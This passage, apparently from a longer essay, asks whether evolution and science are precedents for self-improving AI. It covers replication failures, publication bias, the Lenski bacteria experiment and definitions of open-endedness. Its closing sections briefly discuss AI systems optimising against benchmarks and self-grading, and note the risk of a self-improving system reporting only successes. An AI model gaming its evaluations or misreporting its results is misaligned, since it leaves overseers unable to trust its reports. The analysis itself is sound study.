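The philosopher Karl Popper held that a failed prediction can refute a general theory, but no number of successful predictions can prove one. He therefore thought scientists should propose bold theories, try hard to refute them, and keep those that survive until they find better ones. He called this process conjecture and refutation and compared it to natural selection, except that it eliminates theories rather than the people who believe them.

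According to Stein and Lipton (1989), the psychologist Donald Campbell wanted to explain three kinds of fit: between organisms and their environments, between visual perception and the world, and between scientific theories and the world. He explained all three by blind variation and selective retention, which means producing variants without knowing which are any good and keeping those that work. According to *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, variation is blind when the value of the new items can't bias the process that generates them. It doesn't have to be random. Some mutations are much more common than others, for example, but not because they are more useful.

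In his 1988 book *Science as a Process*, the philosopher David Hull described how selection works among scientists. Ideas spread through papers and students, much as genes spread through offspring. Scientists want credit, and they get it when other scientists use their work. Scientists who build on a false result are likely to waste months, so they have a selfish reason to check the work they use. Hull's account doesn't require scientists to be unusually honest or open-minded.

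Experimental science most resembles biological evolution in how scientists decide which ideas to keep, since they propose something, get a noisy result, and accept or drop the idea. The resemblance is weaker in how they come up with ideas. A chemist who wants a better battery electrolyte starts with substances that conduct ions and don't attack the electrodes, and ignores millions of others. In *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980), Thagard calls the similarities between biological and scientific development superficial and argues that the history of science needs a non-Darwinian account.

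Defenders of Campbell reply that the knowledge behind informed guesses came from earlier blind trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* makes this argument while conceding that people rarely try things at random. They may be right about where the knowledge came from, but a chemist who has it today isn't guessing blindly, and would need vastly more trials without it. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, thinks the dispute has lasted more than half a century partly because neither side defined "blindness" properly. He treats blindness as a matter of degree, and proposes to describe each idea by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness.

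Scientists also judge theories by argument, so they can reject an idea without testing it, whereas natural selection can eliminate a mutation only after it occurs. In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual-motion machines, although it had not tested them all. Losee notes in *Philosophy of Science and the Theory of Natural Selection* that the usefulness of the analogy between evolution and science depends on how much weight one gives to differences like these.

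### What share of positive findings are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how often a positive result is correct. He considered a field that tests many possible relationships, for example between particular genes and a disease. Some of these relationships exist and others don't. Three quantities matter:

- R is the ratio of real relationships to non-existent ones among those the field tests. If R = 0.1, there is one real relationship for every ten that don't exist, so a hypothesis picked at random has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being true.
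- α is the chance that a study finds a relationship that doesn't exist. Most researchers set it at 0.05.
- β is the chance that a study misses a relationship that does exist. The study's power is 1 − β, and it rises with the sample size and with the strength of the effect.

The share of positive findings that are true, which Ioannidis calls the positive predictive value (PPV), is

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

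Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false (R = 0.1). With α = 0.05, 50 of the false hypotheses produce a positive result. If power is 0.8, 80 of the true ones do too, so 80 of the 130 positive results are correct, or about 62%. If power is 0.2, only 20 of the true ones do, and the share falls to 20 of 70, or about 29%. Low power therefore makes a study's positive results less trustworthy, as well as causing it to miss true effects.

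| | Power 0.8 | Power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 94% | 80% |
| R = 0.1 | 62% | 29% |
| R = 0.01 | 14% | 4% |

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gave a simpler form of the formula, in which the odds that a hypothesis is true after a positive study are R × (1 − β)/α. With R = 0.1, power 0.8 and α = 0.05, each positive result multiplies the odds by 16. One positive result raises them from 0.1 to 1.6, and a second, independent one raises them to 25.6, a probability of 96%.

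All of this assumes honest, well-run studies. Ioannidis adds a bias term u, the fraction of would-be negative analyses that researchers report as positive because they dropped some patients, changed the outcome they were measuring or tried several analyses. With u = 0.1 in the example, 95 of the 950 correct negatives become false positives, and the share of positive findings that are true falls from 62% to 36% at power 0.8.

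A positive finding is also less reliable when many teams work on the same question. If ten teams independently test a false hypothesis at α = 0.05, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 40%. If researchers remember only that result, the probability that a positive finding is true falls from 62% to about 20%. Anyone who tests the same change repeatedly and keeps it after the first success has this problem.

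Ioannidis used the formula to estimate how likely positive findings from different kinds of research are to be true. His estimate was about 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment that started with a 50% chance of working, and about one in four for small early-phase trials. He thought almost every positive finding from searches through thousands of genes was false.

### Objections to the assumptions

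The formula is Bayes' theorem, and the dispute is about the numbers that go into it. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that nobody knows the chance that a hypothesis is true before testing it. He also notes that Ioannidis relies on published studies himself, so his case gets weaker if he is right that such studies are unreliable.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they find the "proof" partly circular. They object that under the model, no study or even combination of studies can provide more than modest evidence. Even with perfect tests, where α and β are both zero, the share of claimed findings that are true is only R/(R + u). If the pre-study odds R and the bias u are both 0.1, that share is 50%, however much data anyone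 collects. So a lot of the pessimism comes from assuming that bias doesn't shrink as the evidence becomes stronger. Ioannidis (2007) replied that even with no bias, the share probably stays below half for most research other than large studies and randomised trials.

Another objection is that relationships are rarely simply true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes Ioannidis's framework as borrowed largely from the interpretation of medical tests, where a patient either has the disease or doesn't. Effects in most sciences vary in size, as selection coefficients do. If a drug lowered blood pressure by a hundredth of what its trial reported, Ioannidis's framework would count the finding as true, although adopting the drug would bring hardly any improvement.

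### What replication projects found

Researchers can avoid guessing R by repeating published studies. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of early attempts in genetics. It found that of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the reported effects. Almost all of the original studies (97%) had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large.

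The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE, a larger project that finished in 2026 and involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For its replication study, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They sampled the papers at random but could only test those for which they found a willing and able team. Half of the replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance.

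The replications showed a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. Chance alone would produce a significant opposite result in about one in 40 tests of an effect that doesn't exist, so some of the original claims probably had the direction wrong, at least for the people in the replications. In evolutionary terms, those claims were harmful changes, not just neutral ones. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications.

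The 49.3% success rate depends on the choice of measure. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the old data with the new, which counts the original evidence a second time. They also replicated only positive findings, which are more likely than average to have benefited from luck, so some shrinkage in the effects was inevitable. A failed replication can be wrong, and a successful one can repeat a flaw in the original, such as a questionnaire that doesn't measure what it should.

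Still, a success rate of 49.3% suggests that roughly 48% of the papers' claims were true, assuming that replications of true claims always succeed and replications of false ones succeed 2.5% of the time by luck. The actual figure is probably higher, because some replications will have missed real effects that were smaller than the papers reported. These numbers come from the social and behavioural sciences and are weak evidence about physics or chemistry.

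### How a false claim becomes a fact

A field's accepted facts can be more reliable than its published findings, because a community usually wants several studies before it settles a claim. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled how well this requirement prevents errors. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ₀ of the negative ones. Readers, unaware that negative results are missing, update their belief after each paper using Bayes' theorem until they are 99.9% sure that the claim is true or 99.9% sure that it is false.

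Suppose a claim is false, tests of it use α = 0.05 and have power 0.8, and journals publish every positive result but only 5% of negative ones. Out of 100 tests, about 5 come out positive and 95 negative, so readers see the 5 positives and about 5 of the negatives. A reader who assumes that all results were published multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 for each positive result and divides them by 4.75 for each negative one. Starting from even odds, this reader becomes 99.8% confident in the false claim after seeing five of each.

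In this example, belief in a false claim rises on average whenever journals publish less than about 9% of negative results. Publication rates near this threshold do occur. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator. It found that journals had published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative. They had published another 5 of the negative studies as positive.

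Asking for stronger evidence doesn't solve this problem. If the average paper moves belief in the wrong direction, requiring more papers makes people more certain of the wrong conclusion. As with Kimura's changing winters, more trials don't average away an influence that they all share. Publishing more negative results does help, especially once the claim is widely believed, because negative results are then surprising and easier to publish. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to small facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, unlike the link between smoking and cancer.

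### How poor methods spread

Hull's scientists check each other's work because they need it. But employers and funders often reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated what this does to research methods. Their model has 100 laboratories. Each has a power W and a level of effort e between 1 and 100, which determine its false-positive rate:

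α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer. One hypothesis in ten is true, and only positive results on new hypotheses get published. Nobody cheats or tries to game the system. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a new one opens, copying the methods of a successful one with small random changes.

With power at 0.8, a laboratory with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5%, and one with an effort of 15 has a rate of 20%. Over 1,000 rounds of testing new hypotheses, the first publishes about 78 papers, 28 of them false, and the second about 199, 138 of them false. Laboratories that publish more spread their methods more widely, so average effort declines until it is close to the minimum. The false-positive rate is then about 67%, and 88% of published findings are false. A hypothesis picked at random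 would be false 90% of the time, so the test has become almost worthless.

Smaldino and McElreath then made replications easy to publish in their model and penalized laboratories whose findings failed to replicate by 100 times the value of a paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, because a few careless laboratories always avoided being caught and published the most.

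Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt this model from its written description and reached the same main conclusion, but got a different result in one experiment. The original program contained an error that prevented a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting its success. In the corrected version, laboratories briefly do almost nothing but replications, because these are easy to publish, before careless novel research takes over.

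There is some evidence that real research resembles the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and did not improve, despite decades of papers urging researchers to use larger samples. But real careers also depend on the importance and quality of someone's work, which the model leaves out, so it is best read as showing what would happen if only the number of papers counted.

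### How knowledge accumulates anyway

Many false findings do little damage because nobody uses them. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid result matters mainly if it becomes received wisdom in its field, as the belief that stress causes ulcers did. The results that scientists use most are also tested most, often without anyone intending to replicate them. For example, a laboratory whose next experiment depends on a reported reaction will notice if the reaction doesn't work.

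Technology is a tougher version of this check, because whether an engine runs doesn't depend on what its designer believes. But it is better at testing methods than explanations. Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824 while believing heat was a fluid that engines neither create nor destroy. No such fluid exists, yet the engines worked and much of his reasoning about their efficiency survived.

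Independent lines of evidence help because they tend not to share the same mistakes. Nissen and colleagues give the example of Dicer, an enzyme that cuts double-stranded RNA, starting a process that silences genes. The first evidence came from fruit-fly cells. Other laboratories then tested separate parts of the claim in yeast, worms, plants, mice and humans, using genome analysis as well as experiments. Repeating the fly experiment might repeat a mistake in its method, but that mistake is unlikely to affect a plant study that uses a different method.

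Unlike an asexual lineage, science can also recover what it has lost, because rejected theories remain in the published record. Most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that continents move, but they accepted it in the 1960s on new evidence from the sea floor.

The largest contribution may come before any test, when theory and earlier results rule out most of the possible hypotheses and so raise R. In the table above, a positive result from a weak study (power 0.2) is right 80% of the time if the hypothesis had an even chance of being true, while one from a strong study is right only 62% of the time if the hypothesis had a one-in-eleven chance. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, extended a model of competing laboratories by letting them spend effort on theory, which raises the chance that the hypotheses they select are true. They found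 that theory can restore careful methods even without replication.

Reasoning before the test isn't always necessary, though. Ioannidis's example of hopeless research was a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of them truly connected with schizophrenia. With α = 0.05 and power 0.6, a positive result has about a 0.12% chance of being true. Geneticists later kept searching without strong theories about which genes mattered, but adopted a threshold of α = 5 × 10⁻⁸. At that level, with power 0.5, the same formula gives 99.9%. In 2014 an international consortium reported 108 regions of the genome associated with schizophrenia, using about 37,000 patients and 113,000 other people. Strict testing made up for the lack of good guesses, but it required an enormous sample and a good deal of statistical reasoning to design the test and rule out other causes of the associations, such as differences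 in ancestry.

Science is therefore a precedent for improvement without proof, but a poor one for improvement by testing alone. Most of its successes came from people who used what they already knew to choose tests, notice misleading results and work out why something had failed. Their reasoning was fallible and fell far short of the proofs a Gödel machine requires. Natural selection is a closer precedent for an AI system that tries changes at random and keeps those that score best. A system that can form good hypotheses about its own design would be more like a scientist. It would probably need fewer trials and accept fewer changes that aren't improvements, provided that it doesn't share scientists' habit of reporting only their successes.

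## Whether the improvement was sustained and open-ended

The argument from precedent assumes that evolution and science kept producing new and better results with no sign of a limit. People who argue about this often mean different things. A process can keep changing without getting better, as when a population fixes one neutral mutation after another. It can keep getting better by a fixed measure without producing anything new in kind, as when a sprinter takes a hundredth of a second off her best time every year. It can also keep producing new kinds of thing, such as wings and flowers, even if nobody can rank them on a single scale. Nobody doubts that life and science have kept changing. The disputes are about whether they kept improving and whether they kept producing new kinds of thing, and these questions call for different evidence.

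### Definitions of open-endedness

Some definitions of open-endedness require only change. A finite system that follows fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A row of ten cells that are each on or off has 1,024 possible states, so it starts repeating within 1,024 steps. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) considers pairs of such rows that influence each other, and counts a row's evolution as unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than an isolated row would. This definition doesn't require the states to become more complex or better.

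The philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed a test in 1998 that tries to pick out adaptive change. It treats an evolving system as a collection of components, such as species or genes, and tracks how common each one is over time. It then subtracts what chance alone would have produced. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the three resulting measures:

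- diversity, the number of components in the system;
- mean cumulative activity, the adaptive success that each component has built up over its lifetime, averaged over all components;
- new activity, the contribution of components that have only recently succeeded well enough for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

A system shows unbounded evolution if new activity is always positive and diversity or mean cumulative activity grows without limit. Suppose a population consists of one type at a time, and a fitter type replaces it every 500 generations forever. Diversity stays at one and no type has time to build up much activity, so the population fails the test, even though its fitness may rise without limit. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers this the best available test, but notes that it doesn't show whether new traits build on earlier ones or merely recombine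 them.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, inventions or strategies for a game. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

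- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something even less predictable later.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Having seen more of the past always helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and nothing after that is harder to predict. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

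The definition doesn't mention improvement. What counts as interesting depends on which features the observer tries to predict. The definition also sets no minimum pace, since an error of ℓ = 1 − t/T satisfies both conditions even though it never exceeds 1.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best data on sustained improvement come from an experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture to a flask of fresh medium with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 generations) and use up the glucose. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so all new variation comes from mutation. The team freezes samples every 500 generations, and the frozen bacteria stay alive. The populations had recently reached 75,000 generations when Lenski wrote *Revisiting the Design of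 the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* (2023).

Because the ancestors are still alive, researchers can compete them against their descendants. They mix the two in equal parts, let them grow under the usual conditions, and count both before and after. A neutral genetic marker makes the colonies of one red and the other white. Fitness is the ratio of the descendants' growth rate to the ancestors'. If the descendants multiply 170-fold in a day and the ancestors 30-fold, their fitness is ln 170 / ln 30, or about 1.51.

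In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. With w for average fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations, the curves were:

with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007·t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves flatten over time, but the first can never rise above about 1.70, while the second, a power law, has no limit. The power law fitted the data much better. Fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately, whereas the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. A power law also follows from a simple model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter.

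Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the curves on 10,000 new generations. To detect the small gains they expected, they ran more than 1,100 competitions, all against the same 40,000-generation strain. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness in the nine populations they could measure rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling 1.3%. All nine populations improved, though one gained only half as much as the average despite starting with the lowest fitness. It seems to have evolved to a point where fewer beneficial mutations were available.

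This is good evidence that improvement can continue for a long time, but the improvement is very slow. On the fitted power law, the bacteria would become twice as fit as their ancestor after about 120 years, three times as fit after 8,500 years, and ten times as fit after 2.7 billion years. In the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^φ, which produces an explosion only when φ is above 1, this curve corresponds to a φ of about −9.5. The data count against a fitness ceiling near 1.70, but they can't rule out a higher one, because a curve that levelled off at 5 could look almost the same over 60,000 generations.

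Fitness is usually measured by comparing growth per generation, but it can also be measured by comparing growth per daily cycle. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, showed that fitness per generation could in principle keep rising after fitness per cycle had levelled off. When they reanalysed the 2013 data, the long-term trend was the same by both measures, but the ranking of the twelve populations differed at almost every time point.

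The genome data measure genetic change rather than improvement. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals and found signs of rapid adaptation throughout, although fitness was rising more and more slowly. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors*, which reuses the data, describes the rate of molecular evolution as almost steady. Anyone who measured progress by the number of new mutations would therefore have missed the slowdown in fitness gains.

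### The bacteria that eat citrate

The clearest example of a new ability appeared in only one population. The medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* can't use as food when oxygen is present, an inability biologists treat as a defining trait of the species. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that for more than 30,000 generations no population evolved to use citrate, although each had tested billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability. Its size rose several-fold, and the older type survived beside the new one for some 10,000 generations before dying out, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. None of the other eleven populations had acquired the ability after 70,000 generations.

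The frozen samples let the researchers restart evolution from different points in the population's history. As Blount (2011) describes in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, bacteria from the ancestor and from early samples never evolved to use citrate, but bacteria from later samples sometimes did. Earlier mutations had apparently made this more likely. The decisive mutation rearranged the DNA, placing the bacteria's existing gene for a citrate transporter next to a different promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches genes on.

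Researchers dispute how remarkable this was. In 2016 a group led by the microbiologist Scott Minnich obtained citrate-using bacteria within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for them directly, with citrate as the main food. They concluded that the long wait came from Lenski's conditions, and that nothing really new had evolved, since the transporter already existed. The first conclusion seems fair, and means that the rate of innovation depends on which traits the environment selects for. The second sets a very high standard for novelty, because evolution usually puts old parts to new uses.

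Entirely new genetic parts may be less rare than the citrate case suggests. A later LTEE study found that evolved bacteria transcribed stretches of DNA that their ancestor did not, usually because a rearrangement had put an existing promoter in front of them. Such "proto-genes" can persist and could become working genes. Most of the mutations responsible occurred early in the experiment, often within the first 20,000 generations.

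### What a constant environment can show

The experiment is strong evidence that a population in an unchanging environment can keep improving for far longer than anyone had reason to expect, though biologists have often presumed that it must eventually run out of ways to improve. Because researchers compare the bacteria with a distant ancestor, they can also tell whether the bacteria have improved overall or only outcompeted the generation before. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, recounts an experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which each new type of yeast outcompeted the one before, yet fitness declined over the long run. Type B beat A and C beat B, but A could beat C. Tests on one of the *E. coli* populations found no sign of this pattern.

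But the measure covers only growth in one medium. All twelve populations lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose early in the experiment, so by another measure they got worse. A flask of glucose also supports few ways of life, though the bacteria have created some themselves. In one population, two lineages have coexisted for over 40,000 generations because one is better at using glucose and the other at using the acetate that the bacteria excrete. Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether selection can keep producing new ways of life indefinitely, because it has no predators or parasites and its designers deliberately kept the environment simple.

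### Progress in the history of life

Life began with something simpler than a bacterium and now includes whales and humans. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this doesn't require any tendency towards complexity. Life started near a lower limit, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. If many lineages start at zero, gain or lose one unit of complexity at random in every period, and can't go below zero, their average complexity is about 8 after 100 periods and about 80 after 10,000, even though gains are no more likely than losses except at the limit. Most lineages stay fairly simple, and Gould stressed that bacteria are still the most common form of life.

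In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea described ways to tell such a passive trend from a driven one, in which something pushes lineages upward:

- Look at the simplest members of the group. If they disappear over time, the trend is probably driven.
- Compare ancestors with their descendants. In a passive trend, lineages far from the lower limit decrease in complexity as often as they increase.
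- Look at a subgroup far from the limit. If its members trail off towards high values in the same way as the whole group, the trend is probably driven.

McShea measured the spines of a random sample of mammal lineages and found nearly as many decreases in complexity as increases. Life as a whole also fails the first test for a driven trend, because bacteria still exist. But some groups pass. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues found that limbs had become more specialised in many separate lineages of crustaceans. The evidence from body size, which is easier to measure, is mixed. A 2015 study of marine animals led by Noel Heim found that average volume had increased 150-fold over about 540 million years, more than random drift from a small start could explain. Most of the increase came from large-bodied groups producing more new genera, and only part came from growth within groups.

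None of these studies measures whether organisms got better, since a more complex spine isn't necessarily a better one. Richard Dawkins made this objection to Gould. He proposed defining progress as cumulative improvement in how well a lineage is adapted to its own way of life, and thought it common over moderate periods, especially in arms races between predators and prey. The eye is hard to explain as a random walk because it needs many improvements in sequence.

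Arms races also give a reason to doubt overall progress. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that in many groups of organisms, a lineage's risk of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has existed. If lineages became better at surviving, older ones should die out less often. He suggested that each species' environment keeps deteriorating because its competitors, predators and parasites evolve too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

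In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from dated layers of mud in a Belgian pond and exposed them to each other across the years. Parasites infected the fleas of their own time better than those of earlier or later years, but their success against the fleas of their own time didn't rise over the decades, even though both sides had kept adapting. On the other hand, David Raup and Jack Sepkoski found in 1982 that the background rate at which marine families go extinct has fallen since the Cambrian. This could mean that life has become more durable, or that later families contain more species and so take longer to disappear.

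The argument from precedent can still hold if the trend was passive, because even a passive spread eventually produced brains. But with a passive trend, the most complex organism alive at a given time is poor evidence of steady improvement. The fossil record is better evidence that new kinds of organism appeared than that organisms improved on any single scale.

### Why evolution in software levels off

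Evolution in a computer has mostly not been open-ended so far, which suggests that variation and selection alone are not enough. Standish reported in *Diversity Evolution* (2002) that no artificial-life system examined with Bedau's statistics had shown the unbounded growth in diversity seen in the biosphere and possibly in the human economy.

Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown developed in the 1990s, illustrates why. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, into neighbouring cells of a grid. Copying takes processor time, and programs get extra time by performing logical operations on binary numbers they receive, such as outputting a 1 in each position where two inputs both have a 1.

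In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex functions evolve. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine operations by making them run faster. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, which tests whether two inputs match, multiplied it by 32. Starting from a program that could only copy itself, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. As with Valiant's evolvable functions, selection needed rewards for intermediate progress.

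But the same list of rewards also limited improvement. Performing an operation twice earned nothing extra, so the bonuses could multiply a program's basic speed by at most 2²⁵, or about 34 million. A program that performs all nine operations can still improve by copying itself in fewer steps, but it can't earn a reward for any other operation. In other versions of Avida, each operation uses up a limited resource, so several kinds of program can coexist, but the programmer still decides which resources exist.

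One explanation of the plateaus is that living things create opportunities for one another, while most software worlds have a fixed set. Trees made climbing animals possible, and those animals made their parasites possible. The computer scientists Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley included the creation of new opportunities among four conditions they proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. Organisms must meet some minimal criterion to reproduce, their evolution must create new ways to meet it, organisms must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way a genome encodes a body must not limit how complex the body can get.

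A larger set of tasks may only postpone the plateau. AdA, an AI agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month.

Standish found a different obstacle in Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem. The more species it contained, the fewer connections between them it could sustain, so diversity couldn't keep growing unless something also removed connections from the food web. Another possibility is that selection for a high score eliminates variants that might later have led to something new, which is one reason some AI systems keep archives of past variants. Finally, the simulations may be too small, since Avida experiments typically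 involve a few thousand programs and the Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a larger Avida population would still run out of rewards.

### What counts as progress in science

Scientists know more than they did in 1600, but it is harder to define progress without assuming that today's theories are right. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that most research solves puzzles within a shared framework, and that a revolution replaces the framework along with some of the standards for a good solution. A new theory can fail to explain something that the old one explained. Descartes thought that a whirling fluid carried the planets round the Sun, which explained why they all go in the same direction. Newton's law of gravity fits their motions far better but doesn't explain why they share a direction.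 Kuhn thought that later theories are usually better at solving puzzles, but he rejected the idea that they must be getting closer to the truth. He compared science to Darwinian evolution, which has no goal.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan tried to measure scientific progress by problem-solving. A theory gains credit for the empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, and loses credit for anomalies and for conceptual difficulties such as contradictions. The solutions don't have to be true, and the effects they explain don't have to exist. Laudan accepted, for example, that sea serpents posed a genuine problem for naturalists who believed sailors' reports. The philosopher Alexander Bird objected in 2007 that a field could then progress by accumulating false explanations of things that never happened. Replication failures make this a practical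 worry, because a psychologist who explains an effect that later fails to replicate would have contributed to progress by Laudan's measure.

Prediction and control are better measures, because they don't depend on which theory people believe. Good pendulum clocks in the late seventeenth century were wrong by about ten seconds a day. The caesium clock of 1955 would have been wrong by about a second in 300 years, and the best optical clocks today would lose less than a second over the age of the universe. Accuracy improved about a hundred trillion times, and the improvement continued through the change from classical to quantum physics. Weather forecasts three to ten days ahead also gained about a day of useful range per decade, according to a 2015 review by Peter Bauer and colleagues, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

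These measures are narrow, and some have ceilings. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, probably can't reach much beyond two weeks, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow so quickly. Science as a whole can continue to improve after one measure reaches its limit, because scientists keep finding new things to predict and control. Nobody in 1850 could have scored physicists on predicting radioactive decay, because nobody knew it existed.

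By Hughes and colleagues' definition, science and technology are open-ended for human observers only as long as humans can keep learning from the past. Their example is a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full and they have forgotten the definition of a derivative, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and having read more no longer helps. Humans have avoided this so far by compressing what they know. A student today can learn Newton's laws in a few weeks without reading the centuries of astronomical tables that led to them.

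## What tested the changes: the outside world as judge

In both evolution and science, something outside the thing being tested determined whether a change worked. Critics of the argument from precedent say that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would have no such check, so its progress would stall. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an outside check and how much outside checking an AI system needs.

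### Ground truth and proxies

External ground truth is a verdict on a change that the changing system can't set for itself, such as survival or a measurement. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants to improve. A test result can be both. Pupils don't mark their own national exams, so the marks are external, but they are only a proxy for what the pupils understand.

| Test | Can the system set the result? | How the result can mislead |
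|---|---|---|
| A fox chasing a hare | No | It measures escape from foxes and little else |
| A measurement that other laboratories repeat | Hardly | All the laboratories may use the same flawed method |
| A peer reviewer reading a paper | Partly, by writing persuasively | The reviewer sees the paper, not the experiment |
| A benchmark for AI models | Not at first | The questions may leak into training, or cover too little |
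| A model grading its own output | Yes | The same misconception can cause both the error and the approval |

Whether a peer reviewer counts as an outside judge depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Peer review is an external check on the author, who doesn't control the reviewers. It is a much weaker check on the field, because reviewers work in that field, probably learned from the same textbooks as the author, and almost never rerun the experiment. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to a medical journal's reviewers, who found fewer than three on average.

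A benchmark can become less external over time. The model can't change the answer key, but researchers keep the changes that raise the score, so after enough rounds they have selected for whatever the score rewards. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding benchmark. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

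Self-grading is the weakest of these tests. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which models criticised and revised their own text. The gains usually stopped after a few rounds, and models often failed to correct a mistake even when told where it was. Newer models may do better, but any model is likely to approve mistakes that come from its own misconceptions. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and an independent grader approves 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 89% of the time. Now suppose the model grades itself, and half of its wrong answers come from a misconception it still holds, so it approves all of those. An approved answer is then right only 59% of the time. Repeated grading can't raise that above two thirds, because the misconceived answers pass every time.

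### Gwern's two levels

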